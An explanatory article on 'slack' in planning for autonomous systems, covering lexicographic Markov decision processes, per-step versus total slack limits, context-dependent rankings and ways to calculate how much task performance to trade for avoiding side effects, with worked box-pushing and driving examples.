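# Slack in task performance: letting an autonomous system do its task less efficiently to avoid side effects

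## Why let a machine do its task less well?

Slack, in the planning of autonomous systems, is a stated amount by which a system may fall short of its best performance on a task so that it can avoid damage its designers did not foresee. A recurring example in the literature is a robot that has to push a box from one place in a room to another as quickly as possible. Its designers gave it a model of the positions it can occupy, the moves it can make, what each move leads to and how long each move takes. Time is the only thing the robot tries to minimize. A rug lies on the shortest line, so the robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses this example to show how a system can do damage while working as designed. The robot did take the fastest route, but it could not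 take the dirt into account because its designers had left it out of the model.

Designers can add the rug to the model, along with anything else they think of beforehand, but they cannot list everything in every house where the robot will end up. They can also repair the model after each complaint, but this is expensive. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) considers autonomous vehicles whose makers have carefully tested the model for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules. Redesigning the model whenever a new kind of damage turns up may spoil behaviour that already worked, and the makers will probably have to suspend operation until they have tested everything again. The paper proposes leaving the tested part alone and giving the system a second, separate score for the damage it does. The system is allowed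 to lose a limited amount of time, called the slack, to keep that score down.

### The terms

The robot's *primary task* is the job its user assigned to it, here getting the box to its destination. A *side effect* is an undesired effect of the system's actions that occurs in addition to the intended effects and that the system's model leaves out. (Technical papers call this a "negative side effect".) Dirt on a rug is a mild example. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2021 survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Oregon State University's public repository, *Negative Side Effects*, collects similar incidents from news articles and research papers.

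A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action the system takes in each state (for example, "robot here, box there"). The *expected cost* of a policy is the average total cost, such as time, of carrying it out. It is an average because the same policy can take longer on one run than on another. In one of the simulations that Saisubramanian and colleagues ran in 2022, for example, a move succeeds nine times in ten, and otherwise the system slides to the right. Some papers use *reward*, which is cost with its sign reversed.

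The *side-effect penalty* is a number that measures how bad a side effect is. It is separate from the cost of the task, partly because the two have different units (time for pushing the box, money for cleaning the rug). The penalty also depends on the user. The owner of an heirloom carpet would set a higher penalty for a muddy track than the owner of a doormat, so the penalty function in the 2022 paper includes a parameter for the user's tolerance.

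A side effect is *avoidable* if some policy completes the task without causing it. N(ζ, E) is the probability that the side effect occurs when the system follows a sequence of states and actions ζ in an environment E. The side effect is avoidable in E if some policy completes the task and N(ζ, E) = 0 for every sequence ζ it can produce. If the rug covers the whole floor, no such policy exists and the side effect is *unavoidable*. A stain is still avoidable if preventing it takes an hour's detour, because the definition doesn't limit how inefficient the policy can be.

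*Slack*, finally, is the largest loss in expected performance on the primary task that the user allows for the sake of reducing side effects. Let C* be the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves, C(π) the expected cost of a policy π, and δ the slack. A policy is acceptable when

C(π) ≤ C* + δ,

and among the acceptable policies the system should follow the one with the lowest expected penalty. Slack has the task's own units: if the task costs steps, the user grants slack in steps.

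### Three routes across a room

Suppose the robot can choose among three routes in the room. The number of steps each route takes never varies, so the expected number equals the actual number.

| Route | Steps | Side-effect penalty | Steps beyond the fastest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, across the rug | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Partial detour, across one corner of the rug | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Full detour, around the rug | 15 | 0 | 5 |

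With slack 0, only the direct route is acceptable, so the robot takes it and incurs the penalty of 20. With slack 2, the limit rises to 12 steps, which allows the partial detour, and the robot takes that because its penalty is only 5. With slack 5, all three routes are acceptable, and the robot goes all the way round in 15 steps, leaving the rug clean. Saisubramanian's talk slides, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, also explain slack with these figures: a best value of 10 and a slack of 5 give an allowed range from 10 to 15.

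The planner compares each route's steps with the limit and its penalties with those of other routes. It never adds steps to penalties, so the user doesn't have to decide how many steps count as much as one stain. The user does have to decide how much slack to allow, and some of it may make no difference. In this room, slack of 3 or 4 leads to the same route as slack of 2, because no route takes 13 or 14 steps.

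Slack is needed when no policy is both fastest and harmless. In the table, the only fastest policy is the direct route (top row) and the only harmless one is the full detour (bottom row), so an instruction to pick the cleanest of the fastest routes would change nothing. If the room had two ten-step routes and one of them avoided the rug, that instruction would be enough, with slack 0. Saisubramanian and colleagues draw the general situation as two separate regions, one for policies that are optimal for the task and one for policies that avoid the side effect. Slack enlarges the region of acceptable policies, which may then reach the harmless ones. In the invented room, slack 2 is not enough to reach them, but it allows a route that does a quarter of the damage.

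The limit also protects the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues remark in the 2020 paper that if the robot needed ten times as long to get round the rug, the user might prefer some dirt. That is a judgement about what users would want, not a measured result. Ten times as long would be 100 steps here, which a slack of 5 rules out however clean the route.

However, slack does not help a system that has no information about penalties. If the robot has a slack of 5 but no data on rugs, its planner treats all three routes as equally harmless, so there is no reason to leave the direct one. In the 2020 method, the system therefore first collects data on penalties, either from people who approve, correct or demonstrate actions, or by exploring on its own. It then learns to predict penalties in situations it has not encountered before it plans again with the slack.

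### What the system gives up

The box example suggests one form of lost performance, a longer route, which is easy to observe because the robot goes round something.

A vehicle can avoid side effects by taking the same route and arriving a little later. In a simulated driving task used by Saisubramanian and colleagues, a vehicle crosses a grid, and each move adds 1 to the trip's total at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed splashes water, which carries a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 if not. Driving through it slowly carries no penalty. On a hypothetical road of ten moves with three puddles, one of them next to a pedestrian, a trip at full speed totals 10 and incurs a penalty of 20. Slack of 3 lets the vehicle slow down at every puddle, which reduces the penalty to 0. Slack of 1 lets it slow down once, ideally beside the pedestrian, which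 leaves a penalty of 10.

Leaving part of the task undone is a different kind of loss, and it fits the theory less well. A vacuum cleaner could avoid a mess and leave a patch of floor around it dirty. If its task cost is the floor area it misses, the user can grant slack in square metres and the formula above applies unchanged. But the two tasks in the 2022 simulations, box pushing and driving, both end at a destination, and pushing a box only halfway there is useless.

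The 2022 paper warns that a very high slack can let a system leave its task unfulfilled while trying to minimise side effects. Suppose that in the invented room the model counts never delivering the box as 30 steps, and a locked door closes off the full detour. With a slack of 20, standing still becomes acceptable, because 10 + 20 = 30. It also keeps the rug clean, so its penalty is 0, compared with 5 for the partial detour, and the robot stays where it is. If the door were open, the robot would go round the rug, because the full detour also has a penalty of 0 and the method breaks ties in penalty in favour of the policy that does the task better. Too much slack endangers the task mainly when there is no harmless way to finish it.

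### Harm that slack is not meant for

The method applies only to side effects that are "undesirable, but not safety-critical" and that do not stop the system from completing its task. The 2022 paper adds that the side effect occurs immediately, every time the system takes that action in that state, just as the rug gets dirty whenever the box touches it.

The method is restricted to harm that is not safety-critical because its planning model ranks the task strictly above the side effects, and the penalty does not affect which policies are acceptable. With slack 0, the robot crosses the rug whether the penalty is 20 or 20 million. A larger penalty can change which route the robot chooses among those the slack allows, but it can never make the robot take a route slower than the slack allows. That is tolerable when only the rug is at risk, but plainly wrong when a person is lying on it. The survey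 article by Saisubramanian and colleagues describes the approach as unsuitable for safety-critical consequences for this reason, and the 2022 paper acknowledges that such cases may need an ordering that puts avoiding harm ahead of the task.

The line between safety-critical side effects and milder ones is less clear than the term "safety-critical" suggests. The survey classes a vehicle's failure to detect a construction worker's hand gestures as safety-critical, but not a vehicle splashing people as it drives through puddles. It conjectures, without giving a count, that many side effects fall in between, serious enough to need attention but not serious enough to justify withdrawing the system. One of the 2022 simulations includes deep potholes that may damage a car driving through them fast, which is a more serious side effect than a dirty rug.

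The condition that the task still gets done matters because, according to the survey, side effects that don't prevent the task are typically hard to identify at design time. If the rug jammed the robot's wheels, by contrast, the box would never arrive and someone would notice in testing.

### Where the idea came from

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed side effects as one of five research problems on accidents in machine learning. In their example, a robot moving a box knocks over a vase of water in its path. They note that a designer can penalise breaking the vase but may not be able to identify and penalise every possible disruption. An objective that covers only the task gives no weight to anything else, so a system that optimises it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a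 small test environment modelled on the box-pushing game Sokoban.

One remedy Amodei and colleagues suggested was a limited "budget" for impact on the environment. Slack instead limits the extra steps the robot may take, and the robot does as little damage as it can within that limit. In the invented room, an impact budget of 5 would rule out the direct route, and the robot would take the partial detour, the faster of the two remaining routes. But the impact budget would not limit the number of steps, so even if both detours took more than 1,000, the robot would still have to take one of them to deliver the box.

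Slack seems to have first been used against side effects in May 2020, when Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein described the idea in a short conference abstract, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, and tried it on the puddle problem. The fuller 2020 paper followed in July. Both used a planning model for ranked objectives that Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib had built with slack in 2015, and ranked the task first and the side effects second.

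## How does a planner use slack?

The 2015 model builds on the *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical description of a task in which actions can have uncertain results. A Markov decision process has four parts. The *states* are the situations the system can be in, and the *actions* are what it can do. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action, so the planner can ignore how the robot got where it is. The *reward function* gives a number for each step, which is −1 in the box example because every step takes one unit of time.

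These models often include a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that scales down the cost of each later step. With γ = 0.95, the robot's first step costs 1, its second 0.95 and its third about 0.90. Discounting keeps the total finite even if the robot never finishes, because a cost of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 here.

In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015), Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib replaced the single reward with a ranked list of rewards. They call this a *lexicographic* Markov decision process, after dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Mouaddib had already used a strict ranking of this kind in 2004. The 2015 paper calls such rankings too rigid, because they rule out accepting a minimal extra risk even for a large saving in cost, and it adds slack to fix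 this.

Every objective except the last has its own slack. A robot that ranks time first, dirt second and noise third would have one slack for time, measured in steps, and another for dirt, measured in money. Noise needs none, because nothing ranks below it. (The paper's definition lists a slack for the last objective too, but the algorithm never uses it.) For side effects there are usually just two objectives, the task and the penalty, so there is a single slack δ. Saisubramanian and colleagues chose this model over a weighted sum partly because it can guarantee a level of performance on the task.

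### Planning twice

The 2015 paper's algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, solves the problem once for each objective. With a task and a side-effect penalty, it works as follows.

1. It ignores the penalty and works out V(s), the lowest expected discounted cost of finishing the task from each state s. It starts with V(s) = 0 everywhere. Then it goes through all the states again and again, each time setting V(s) to the cost of the best action, which is the cost of the step itself plus γ times the average V of the states that may follow. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.95, less than 1 per cent of the original error is left after 100 rounds.
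2. It works out Q(s, a), the expected cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the loss from that one choice. The algorithm keeps an action only if Q(s, a) − V(s) ≤ (1 − γ)δ.
3. It repeats the first step with penalties in place of time, choosing only among the actions it has kept.

The best action for the task has a loss of 0, so at least one action remains in every state. With a third objective, the algorithm would filter the remaining actions again, using the slack for the penalty, before planning for the last objective.

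Since the limit applies to each state separately, the planner doesn't have to track how much slack the robot has already used, which keeps the computation close to ordinary planning. Wray and colleagues timed the planner on road maps of parts of ten American cities. The largest problem, New York with 3,608 states, took about four and a half hours, compared with four hours for a planner that used a single weighted score. The gap was proportionally wider for Austin, at 433 seconds against 99. A version for graphics processors solved the New York problem in under nine minutes.

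### Why the loss stays within the slack

The factor (1 − γ) limits the robot to a small part of the slack δ that the user granted in any one state, because the robot may lose time again at every later step.

Let η stand for the per-step limit, (1 − γ)δ. Suppose that the robot first acts optimally throughout, at a cost of V(s). Now let it follow the new policy for one step and act optimally afterwards. The new policy uses only actions that passed the test, so the cost rises by at most η. If the robot follows the new policy for two steps, the second step can also lose up to η, but it comes one step later, so discounting reduces that to γη. A third step adds at most γ²η. If the new policy replaces the optimal one step by step in this way, the total loss is at most

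η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ.

The proof in the 2015 paper unrolls the policy in the same way. The bound holds from every starting state. It is a guarantee for the worst case, in which the robot picks the most wasteful permitted action at every step. According to the paper, users can relax the bound in practice.

### A fork in the room

The three routes across the invented room show how much a planner can lose through this caution. The following calculation applies the 2015 rule to them and is not from any of the papers. Suppose that the robot chooses its route at a fork and, after its first step, can only go forward along that route. If γ is 0.95, a route of n steps has a discounted cost of (1 − 0.95ⁿ)/0.05.

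| Route | Steps | Discounted cost | Loss at the fork | Slack needed under the per-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, across the rug | 10 | 8.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial detour | 12 | 9.19 | 1.17 | 23.4 |
| Full detour | 15 | 10.73 | 2.71 | 54.2 |

If a user who wants a clean rug grants a slack of 2.71, the amount the full detour loses, the per-step limit is 0.05 × 2.71, or about 0.14. The full detour's whole loss falls on one choice, at the fork, so the algorithm discards the detour there. It discards the partial detour too, and the robot crosses the rug. To keep the full detour, the user would have to grant a slack of 2.71/0.05, or about 54.2, which is 20 times the detour's loss.

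A slack of 54.2 no longer protects the task. If the robot never delivered the box, its discounted cost would be 20, only about 12 more than that of the direct route. The robot could therefore do anything, or nothing, and stay within the slack.

Standing still is also where the per-step limit is exactly right. If the robot waits for one step at the fork and then takes the direct route, its cost is 1 + 0.95 × 8.03, or about 8.62, a loss of 0.60. Waiting leaves it in the same state as before, so a rule that let it wait once would let it wait for ever, and the losses would add up to 0.60/0.05, or about 12. The algorithm forbids waiting if the slack is below that total and permits waiting for ever if the slack is above it. A looser per-step limit would therefore break the guarantee, even though the existing limit is far too strict for the choice of route at the fork, where the robot can lose time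 only once.

The same problem arises in the driving example. With γ = 0.95 and a slack of 3, the per-step limit is 0.15. Slowing down adds 1 to the cost of a single move, so the vehicle is not allowed to slow down at any of the three puddles, even though slowing down at all of them would add less than 3 to the total cost.

The problem gets worse as γ approaches 1 and later steps count more fully. At γ = 0.99, the user has to grant slack equal to 100 times the loss from the detour. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the limit is (1 − 1)δ = 0, however much slack the user grants, so the robot may choose only among the fastest routes. The 2015 model excludes this case by requiring γ to be below 1, but not discounting is the natural way to count steps across a room, where the tenth step matters as much as the first.

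### One limit for the whole trip

Researchers soon noticed this weakness. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), write that the per-step rule overconstrains the available actions. They credit Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, two of whom had also written the original paper, with showing in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (2015) that the resulting policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. The fork shows why the damage has no upper limit. If the rug were worth 20 million, the per-step rule would still send the robot across it, while a policy that loses just 2.71 would leave it clean.

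To fix this, the planner can apply the slack to the total loss from the starting state and drop the limit on single steps. A policy π is then acceptable if C(π) ≤ C* + δ. Every policy that passes the per-step test meets this condition, but so do many others, including the full detour with a slack of 2.71. Miura and colleagues don't use discounting, so in their version a slack of 5 means five steps.

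The planning now takes a different form, which Pineda and colleagues introduced. The planner first finds the lowest possible task cost, 10 steps in the room, and adds the slack to get a ceiling of 15. It then minimises the expected penalty under that ceiling. This is a *constrained* Markov decision process, a well-studied type of problem in which one objective is optimised while others stay within fixed limits. Here, though, the user doesn't have to know a sensible ceiling in advance. A ceiling of 9 steps would be impossible to meet, but adding slack to the lowest possible cost gives a ceiling that always allows at least the fastest policy.

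A planner can solve such a problem by linear programming, a method for finding the best values of many unknowns when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums of those unknowns. Each unknown, x(s, a), is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s during a trip. The robot must leave each state as often as it enters it, except at the start and the goal. The expected number of steps is the sum of all the x(s, a), and the expected penalty is the sum of each x(s, a) times the penalty for that action. The planner minimises the expected penalty while keeping the expected number of steps to at most 15, then derives the policy from how often each action occurs in each state.

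The solution may be for the robot to choose at random. With a slack of 3 in the invented room, the partial detour is the best a robot can do if it follows a fixed route. If it chose at random, it could take the partial detour two-thirds of the time and the full detour the rest. It would then average exactly 13 steps, and its expected penalty would fall from 5 to about 3.3. Miura and colleagues prove the general point with an example of two paths, where one has zero penalty for the task and the other has zero penalty for the second objective. With a slack of 0.3, a planner that can randomise takes the second path 30 per cent of the time, while a planner limited to fixed choices never takes it.

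People may not want a household robot to behave this way. On every third trip it would take 15 steps, two more than the ceiling, because the slack limits only the average. Its owner would also find it hard to understand why it sometimes goes round the whole rug and sometimes clips its corner, for no visible reason. Miura and colleagues concede that fixed policies can still be useful where people have to interpret them. But fixed policies are harder to compute. Finding the best one under a total limit is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) examines whether one can find a nearly optimal fixed policy quickly, with the example of a car that needs the fastest fixed route on a limited tank of fuel.

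A strict ranking without slack avoids much of this. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava et al., 2025) shows that optimal policies under lexicographic rewards keep many of the convenient properties that policies have with a single reward, while optimal policies under constraints do not. Slack on the total loss turns a ranking into a constrained problem, so it limits the loss accurately but gives up some of these properties.

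Miura and colleagues compared the total limit with the 2015 algorithm in simulations. In one rescue mission, gradual changes to the per-step limit produced sudden jumps in rescue time and fuel use, while the total limit traded one for the other more smoothly. On one of three race tracks, the 2015 algorithm didn't give up any time for the lower-priority objectives, although the two methods performed about equally on the other objectives. The researchers set the per-step limit equal to the total slack, without the factor (1 − γ), which gave the older algorithm far more freedom than its guaranteed version allows. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how far the guaranteed version would fall behind.

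Planning with the total limit takes more computation. A plain linear program has to cover every state. Within an hour, it solved none of the test cases for the larger rescue missions, some of which had more than 88 million states. Miura and colleagues used heuristic search, which starts from the robot's present state and explores only states that look relevant. It solved 17 to 28 of every 30 cases and typically generated only a few thousand states.

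Their analysis also applies to the robot that stands still to spare the rug. They prove that if the task can be finished with certainty from every state, and if every policy that might never finish has an infinite expected task cost, then the best policy within the slack also finishes with certainty. Counting steps without discounting meets the second condition, because a robot that never arrives keeps adding steps. When both conditions hold, no finite slack can make doing nothing acceptable. Doing nothing can become acceptable again if the designers assign failure a finite penalty, such as 30 steps, or if they discount, since at γ = 0.95 the total task cost of waiting forever is only 20.

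With three or more objectives, allowing more slack in the first can worsen the result for the last. Suppose the robot gets more time and uses it to make less dirt. The planner sets the limit on dirt at the lowest achievable amount plus the allowed slack, so the limit falls too. That can leave less room for reducing noise, the third objective, and the robot may end up louder than before. Miura and colleagues describe this effect in their race-track results.

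### Rankings that change with the situation

In some situations, protecting the carpet should take priority over the task. The 2015 model already allows this by dividing the states into groups and giving each group its own ranking of objectives.

Wray and colleagues used the example of a semi-autonomous car that can drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles an hour. The driver has to steer on other roads. Each state includes the last two intersections, whether the driver is tired and whether the car is driving itself. An attentive driver becomes tired with a probability of 0.1 at each transition. While the driver is attentive, travel time ranks first and fatigue second, with a slack of 10 seconds in the expected time to the destination. Once the driver is tired, the order is reversed. On a map of part of Boston, the policy sent attentive drivers along a more direct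 route and tired drivers along a longer one on which the car could drive itself. The tired drivers' longer route results from the change in ranking, so the example does not show the effect of the slack alone.

With several groups of states, the algorithm works on one group at a time and holds the values of all other states fixed. After the last group it starts again, because a change in one group can alter the best choice in another. Wray and colleagues prove that this process converges, assuming that the group with the largest remaining error settles first and then stops changing. They consider this plausible where one group contains the goal and the others depend on it. They also prove that the resulting policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome that no player can improve by changing only their own choice. Here the players are the groups of states. This is a weaker assurance than finding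 the best overall policy, because an equilibrium can, in general, still be bad for all the players.

Wray's 2019 dissertation, *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy*, loosens the ranking in a different way, by replacing the list of objectives with a graph whose arrows show which objectives take priority over others. Two objectives can then both rank below travel time without either ranking above the other. Each objective still has its own slack. The dissertation applies the model to autonomous vehicles that accept a somewhat longer journey so that they can drive autonomously for more of it.

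### Policies that send a robot in circles

Changing the ranking of objectives along the way can produce a policy that makes sense in every room but never reaches the goal. For example, a robot in a corridor may have two routes to its destination, a short one through a room with a rug and a long one around that room. In the corridor it ranks time first, so it enters the room. In the room it ranks protecting the rug first, so it turns back to take the long route. Back in the corridor, it ranks time first again and re-enters the room. The robot would have arrived if it had kept either ranking throughout.

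Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, designed a planner that finds and repairs such loops. They object that the 2015 approach has no systematic way to decide which states belong together, uses the same rewards in every group, and has no tool for resolving contradictory actions. Their planner works with *contexts*, such as "construction zone" or "highway". Each context has its own ranking of objectives and its own rewards, and a map assigns every state to one context. The contexts are also ranked by priority, which settles cases where a state could belong to more than one. The formal definition of their model contains no slack, so the ranking within each context is strict.

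The planner first computes a separate policy for each context, as if that context applied everywhere. It then combines them by taking each state's action from the policy for that state's context. The combined policy can contain loops, so the planner checks whether the robot can get to the goal from every state. It gives the goal a value of 1 and works backwards, giving a state a positive value if the action chosen there can lead to another state with a positive value. The corridor and the room in the example would both stay at 0, because each leads only to the other.

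When the planner finds such states, it identifies the lowest-priority context among them. It keeps the actions in all higher-priority contexts fixed and computes new policies for the rest. Suppose the room has priority over the corridor. The robot's actions in the room stay fixed, and the planner recomputes the policy for the corridor. Entering the room now leads only back out, so the new policy takes the long way round. If the loop had remained, the planner would have added the next context up, and kept adding contexts until it had recomputed all of them from the highest priority down.

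The repair works only if some policy respects the priorities and still reaches the goal. Rustagi and colleagues assume that such a policy exists. If the long way round were closed and the ranking in the room always kept the robot off the rug, replanning for the corridor would not help.

The planner was tested in three simulations: an underwater robot that collects samples near corals, a warehouse robot and a semi-autonomous taxi. For the underwater robot, for example, avoiding damage to the corals ranks above delivering the sample. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the system reached its goal, averaged over 100 trials in five versions of each simulation.

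| Planner | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 model, adapted to several contexts | 39.2 | 28.3 | 88.7 |
| Contextual planner without repair | 88.4 | 83.0 | 95.2 |
| Contextual planner with repair | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Contextual planner with repair and a learned map | 97.2 | 96.4 | 62.8 |

Results were similar in five trials with a small wheeled robot in an indoor mock-up of the warehouse. The robot did not reach the goal without the repair step. In *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi (2025) later extended the approach to several systems working side by side, to reduce side effects caused by their joint actions, such as damage that occurs only when two robots act together.

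In the last row of the table, the planner had to infer which context applied in each state from ten demonstrations by a simulated expert, by finding which context's policy would have chosen the same actions. The taxi reached its destination in fewer than two thirds of the trials, and results varied widely between trials, even though the check for conflicts found none. The check rejects a policy only if the chance of reaching the goal from some state is exactly zero, so a policy that usually leaves the taxi stuck can still pass. Rustagi and colleagues attribute the failures to wrongly assigned contexts and expect more demonstrations to help.

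## How large should the slack be?

A planner needs a value for the slack before it can start. Wray and colleagues let the designer choose it and used 10 seconds in their driving example. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein added a way to calculate it, first published in 2020.

### Calculating the price of a clean rug

The calculation starts once the system has learned which of its actions cause side effects. It has four steps.

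1. Solve the task while ignoring side effects, and note the lowest expected cost from the starting state. For the three routes across the room, this is 10 steps.
2. Disable every action that has any chance of causing a side effect. This removes the direct route and the partial detour, because both touch the rug.
3. Solve the task again with the actions that remain. The full detour is now the best route, at 15 steps.
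4. Take the difference, 15 − 10 = 5, as the slack. If the task has become impossible, the slack is infinite.

Saisubramanian and colleagues prove by contradiction that this is the smallest slack that avoids the side effect altogether. A slack of 5 is enough because the policy found in the third step is harmless and costs exactly 5 more than the fastest one. No smaller slack would work, because a harmless policy can use only the actions left after the second step, and the policy from the third step has the lowest cost of any that use only those actions.

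The proof assumes that the side effect is avoidable, that the system knows which actions cause it, and that the planner solves both problems exactly. When the side effect is unavoidable, the user can at least infer from the infinite result that no amount of extra time will help.

Knowledge of the side effects is harder to get, and gaps in it shift the estimate. One form of feedback in the 2020 and 2022 papers is *lenient approval*, where a person objects only to severe side effects. If the person accepts dirt on the corner of the rug as mild, the algorithm keeps the partial detour and returns a slack of 2, so the robot clips the corner on every trip. Corrections can raise the estimate instead. When a person stops the system and prescribes a different action, the system assumes that every other action in that state is unacceptable, including harmless ones. It may then disable the 15-step detour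 because the person happened to point to a 17-step one, which raises the estimate to 7.

A planner that stops early can also get the difference wrong. If it estimates the full detour at 14.9 steps, the slack comes out as 4.9 and the real detour slightly exceeds the limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that approximate solutions lose the guarantee, although the system will still reduce side effects as far as the resulting slack allows.

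The proof also depends on an unstated condition, that slack limits the total loss. The planning model in the same papers instead uses the per-step rule from 2015, under which the robot still crosses the rug when the slack equals the detour's loss. Saisubramanian and colleagues ran their tests with a version of the LAO* search algorithm, which may have applied a looser limit.

The algorithm also rules out any route that might cause a side effect, however unlikely. Suppose a fourth route takes 12 steps and brushes the rug once in a thousand trips, with a penalty of 20 each time. Its expected penalty is only 0.02, but the algorithm rejects it and still returns an estimate of 5. The two papers mostly avoid this problem by considering side effects that occur every time the system takes a certain action. The problem arises again if the robot's moves can slip, because the robot might then touch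 the rug on a route that runs right beside it. It has to keep its distance, which makes the detour longer and the estimate higher.

If the owner accepts the calculated slack and all the assumptions hold, planning again with that slack adds nothing, because the robot will take the shortest harmless route, which the algorithm already found in its third step. The number is more useful for helping the owner decide whether a spotless rug is worth five extra steps per trip. It applies to only one starting point and one arrangement of the furniture, so the algorithm has to recalculate it if either changes.

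### A fixed share of the task's cost

An infinite slack sets no limit, so Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack at 15 per cent of the task's expected cost for rooms where the robot could not avoid the rug. They chose this figure, according to *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, because the calculated slack had stayed within 15 per cent "for most problem instances" with avoidable side effects. There were ten such instances, five for box pushing and five for driving, all on grids of 15 by 15 cells.

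In the three-route room, 15 per cent of the fastest route is 1.5 steps, which sets the limit at 11.5 steps. The partial detour takes 12, so the robot crosses the rug, just as it would with no slack. It would need 20 per cent slack for the partial detour and 50 per cent for the full one. Only a planner that can choose between routes at random could use the 1.5 steps. If it took the partial detour with probability 0.75 and the direct route otherwise, it would average 11.5 steps and lower the expected penalty from 20 to 8.75.

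The percentage fails here because the trip is short. Going round the rug adds five steps whether the robot is crossing one room or the whole house, so 15 per cent would cover the detour only on a trip of 34 steps or more. A percentage makes more sense when longer trips bring more chances to do damage, as a road with puddles might. A vehicle that slows down for every puddle loses 1 each time, so 15 per cent is enough if no more than 15 in every 100 moves go through a puddle. The ten-move road with three puddles would need 30 per cent. A pothole simulation in the 2022 paper used 25 per cent.

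Discounting makes the 15 per cent figure harder to apply to other problems. The tests used a discount factor of 0.95, which gives detours less weight because the extra moves come at the end of the journey. On a journey of 28 moves, the distance between opposite corners of the test grid, a detour of five moves adds about 18 per cent to the number of moves but only about 7 per cent to the discounted cost. If the 15 per cent refers to discounted costs, as the set-up suggests, it would often correspond to more than 15 per cent in actual moves. Even in the three-route room, 15 per cent of the discounted cost would be just enough to allow the partial detour, provided the limit applied to the total loss.

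A percentage slack also depends on which score the designers treat as zero. Suppose they score the box task by giving the robot 100 points for delivery and taking off 1 for each step. The fastest route is unchanged but now scores 90, so a slack of 15 per cent allows 13.5 extra steps, nine times as many as before. A slack of five steps allows the same delay under both scoring systems.

The ten instances indicate how many extra steps it takes to avoid a side effect completely. Even if the share held up on many more maps, it would not tell the user how much slack to allow when the side effect is unavoidable. In that case, the user wants to know how much damage each extra step would prevent, which could be almost all of it or almost none.

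### The user's own limit

Saisubramanian and colleagues have the user set the slack when the side effect is unavoidable or when the calculated slack is more than the user will tolerate. If the rug's owner will wait at most three extra steps, the robot plans with a slack of 3 instead of 5 and takes the partial detour.

In principle, the user can allow more than the calculated slack without harm. With a slack of 10, the robot still goes round the rug in 15 steps, because the planner picks the faster route when penalties are equal. But small errors in the learned penalties can lead to needless detours. Saisubramanian and colleagues predict penalties with a regression model, which can produce any number, not just zero or a full penalty. If it predicts a penalty of 0.1 for a clean stretch of floor, the planner will use spare slack to route the robot around that as well.

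Asking users for a limit assumes that they can give a sensible one. According to Miura and colleagues, this kind of planning makes the "implicit assumption" that, for some problems, people find it easier to state an acceptable deviation from the best result than a fixed ceiling. They don't test this assumption. It has some merit, since "up to five minutes later than necessary" makes sense to someone who has no idea how long the trip takes. But the user still doesn't know what the five minutes will achieve, and the 2022 paper acknowledges that choosing the right slack requires a deep understanding of the trade-offs.

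### When the next step is not worth taking

The planner reduces the penalty as far as the slack allows, even when the last part of the slack reduces it only a little. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an example in which a system avoids a side effect entirely if its slack is half the value of its task, but has an expected penalty of only 3 if its slack is a quarter. With the larger slack, the system gives up another quarter of the task's value to reduce the penalty by 3. They write that this would be undesirable in many problems and that their algorithm doesn't weigh the lost value against the reduction in penalty.

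The same thing happens in the three-route room.

| Change of route | Extra steps | Penalty removed | Penalty removed per extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From direct route to partial detour | 2 | 15 | 7.5 |
| From partial detour to full detour | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |

The first two steps provide most of the benefit. An owner might well want the robot to stop there, but with a slack of 5 it will always take the full detour.

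The robot can stop lengthening its route when each extra step would remove fewer than k penalty points. If k is 3, it accepts the partial detour, which removes 7.5 points per extra step, but not the full detour, which removes only 1.7 more points for each step beyond the partial one. Choosing the route with the lowest total of penalty + k × steps gives the same answer. The totals are 20 + 30 = 50 for the direct route, 5 + 36 = 41 for the partial detour and 0 + 45 = 45 for the full detour.

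That total is a weighted sum. To set k, the user has to say how many penalty points are worth one step, which slack was supposed to make unnecessary. But whether the last three steps are worth taking depends on how much the owner minds the dirt compared with the delay, so a rule that avoids this comparison can't determine the right amount of slack. Suppose the robot stops when an extra step removes less than a quarter as much penalty as the first extra steps did. This rule also picks the partial detour, since 1.7 is less than a quarter of 7.5. But it would make the same choice for a doormat and an heirloom carpet, because multiplying all the penalties by a thousand leaves the ratio unchanged.

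The user doesn't have to choose k precisely, however, because any value between 1.7 and 7.5 leads to the partial detour. The slack can also stay in place as a ceiling, with the planner minimising the weighted sum only among routes that take at most 15 steps. A badly chosen k can then add at most five steps.

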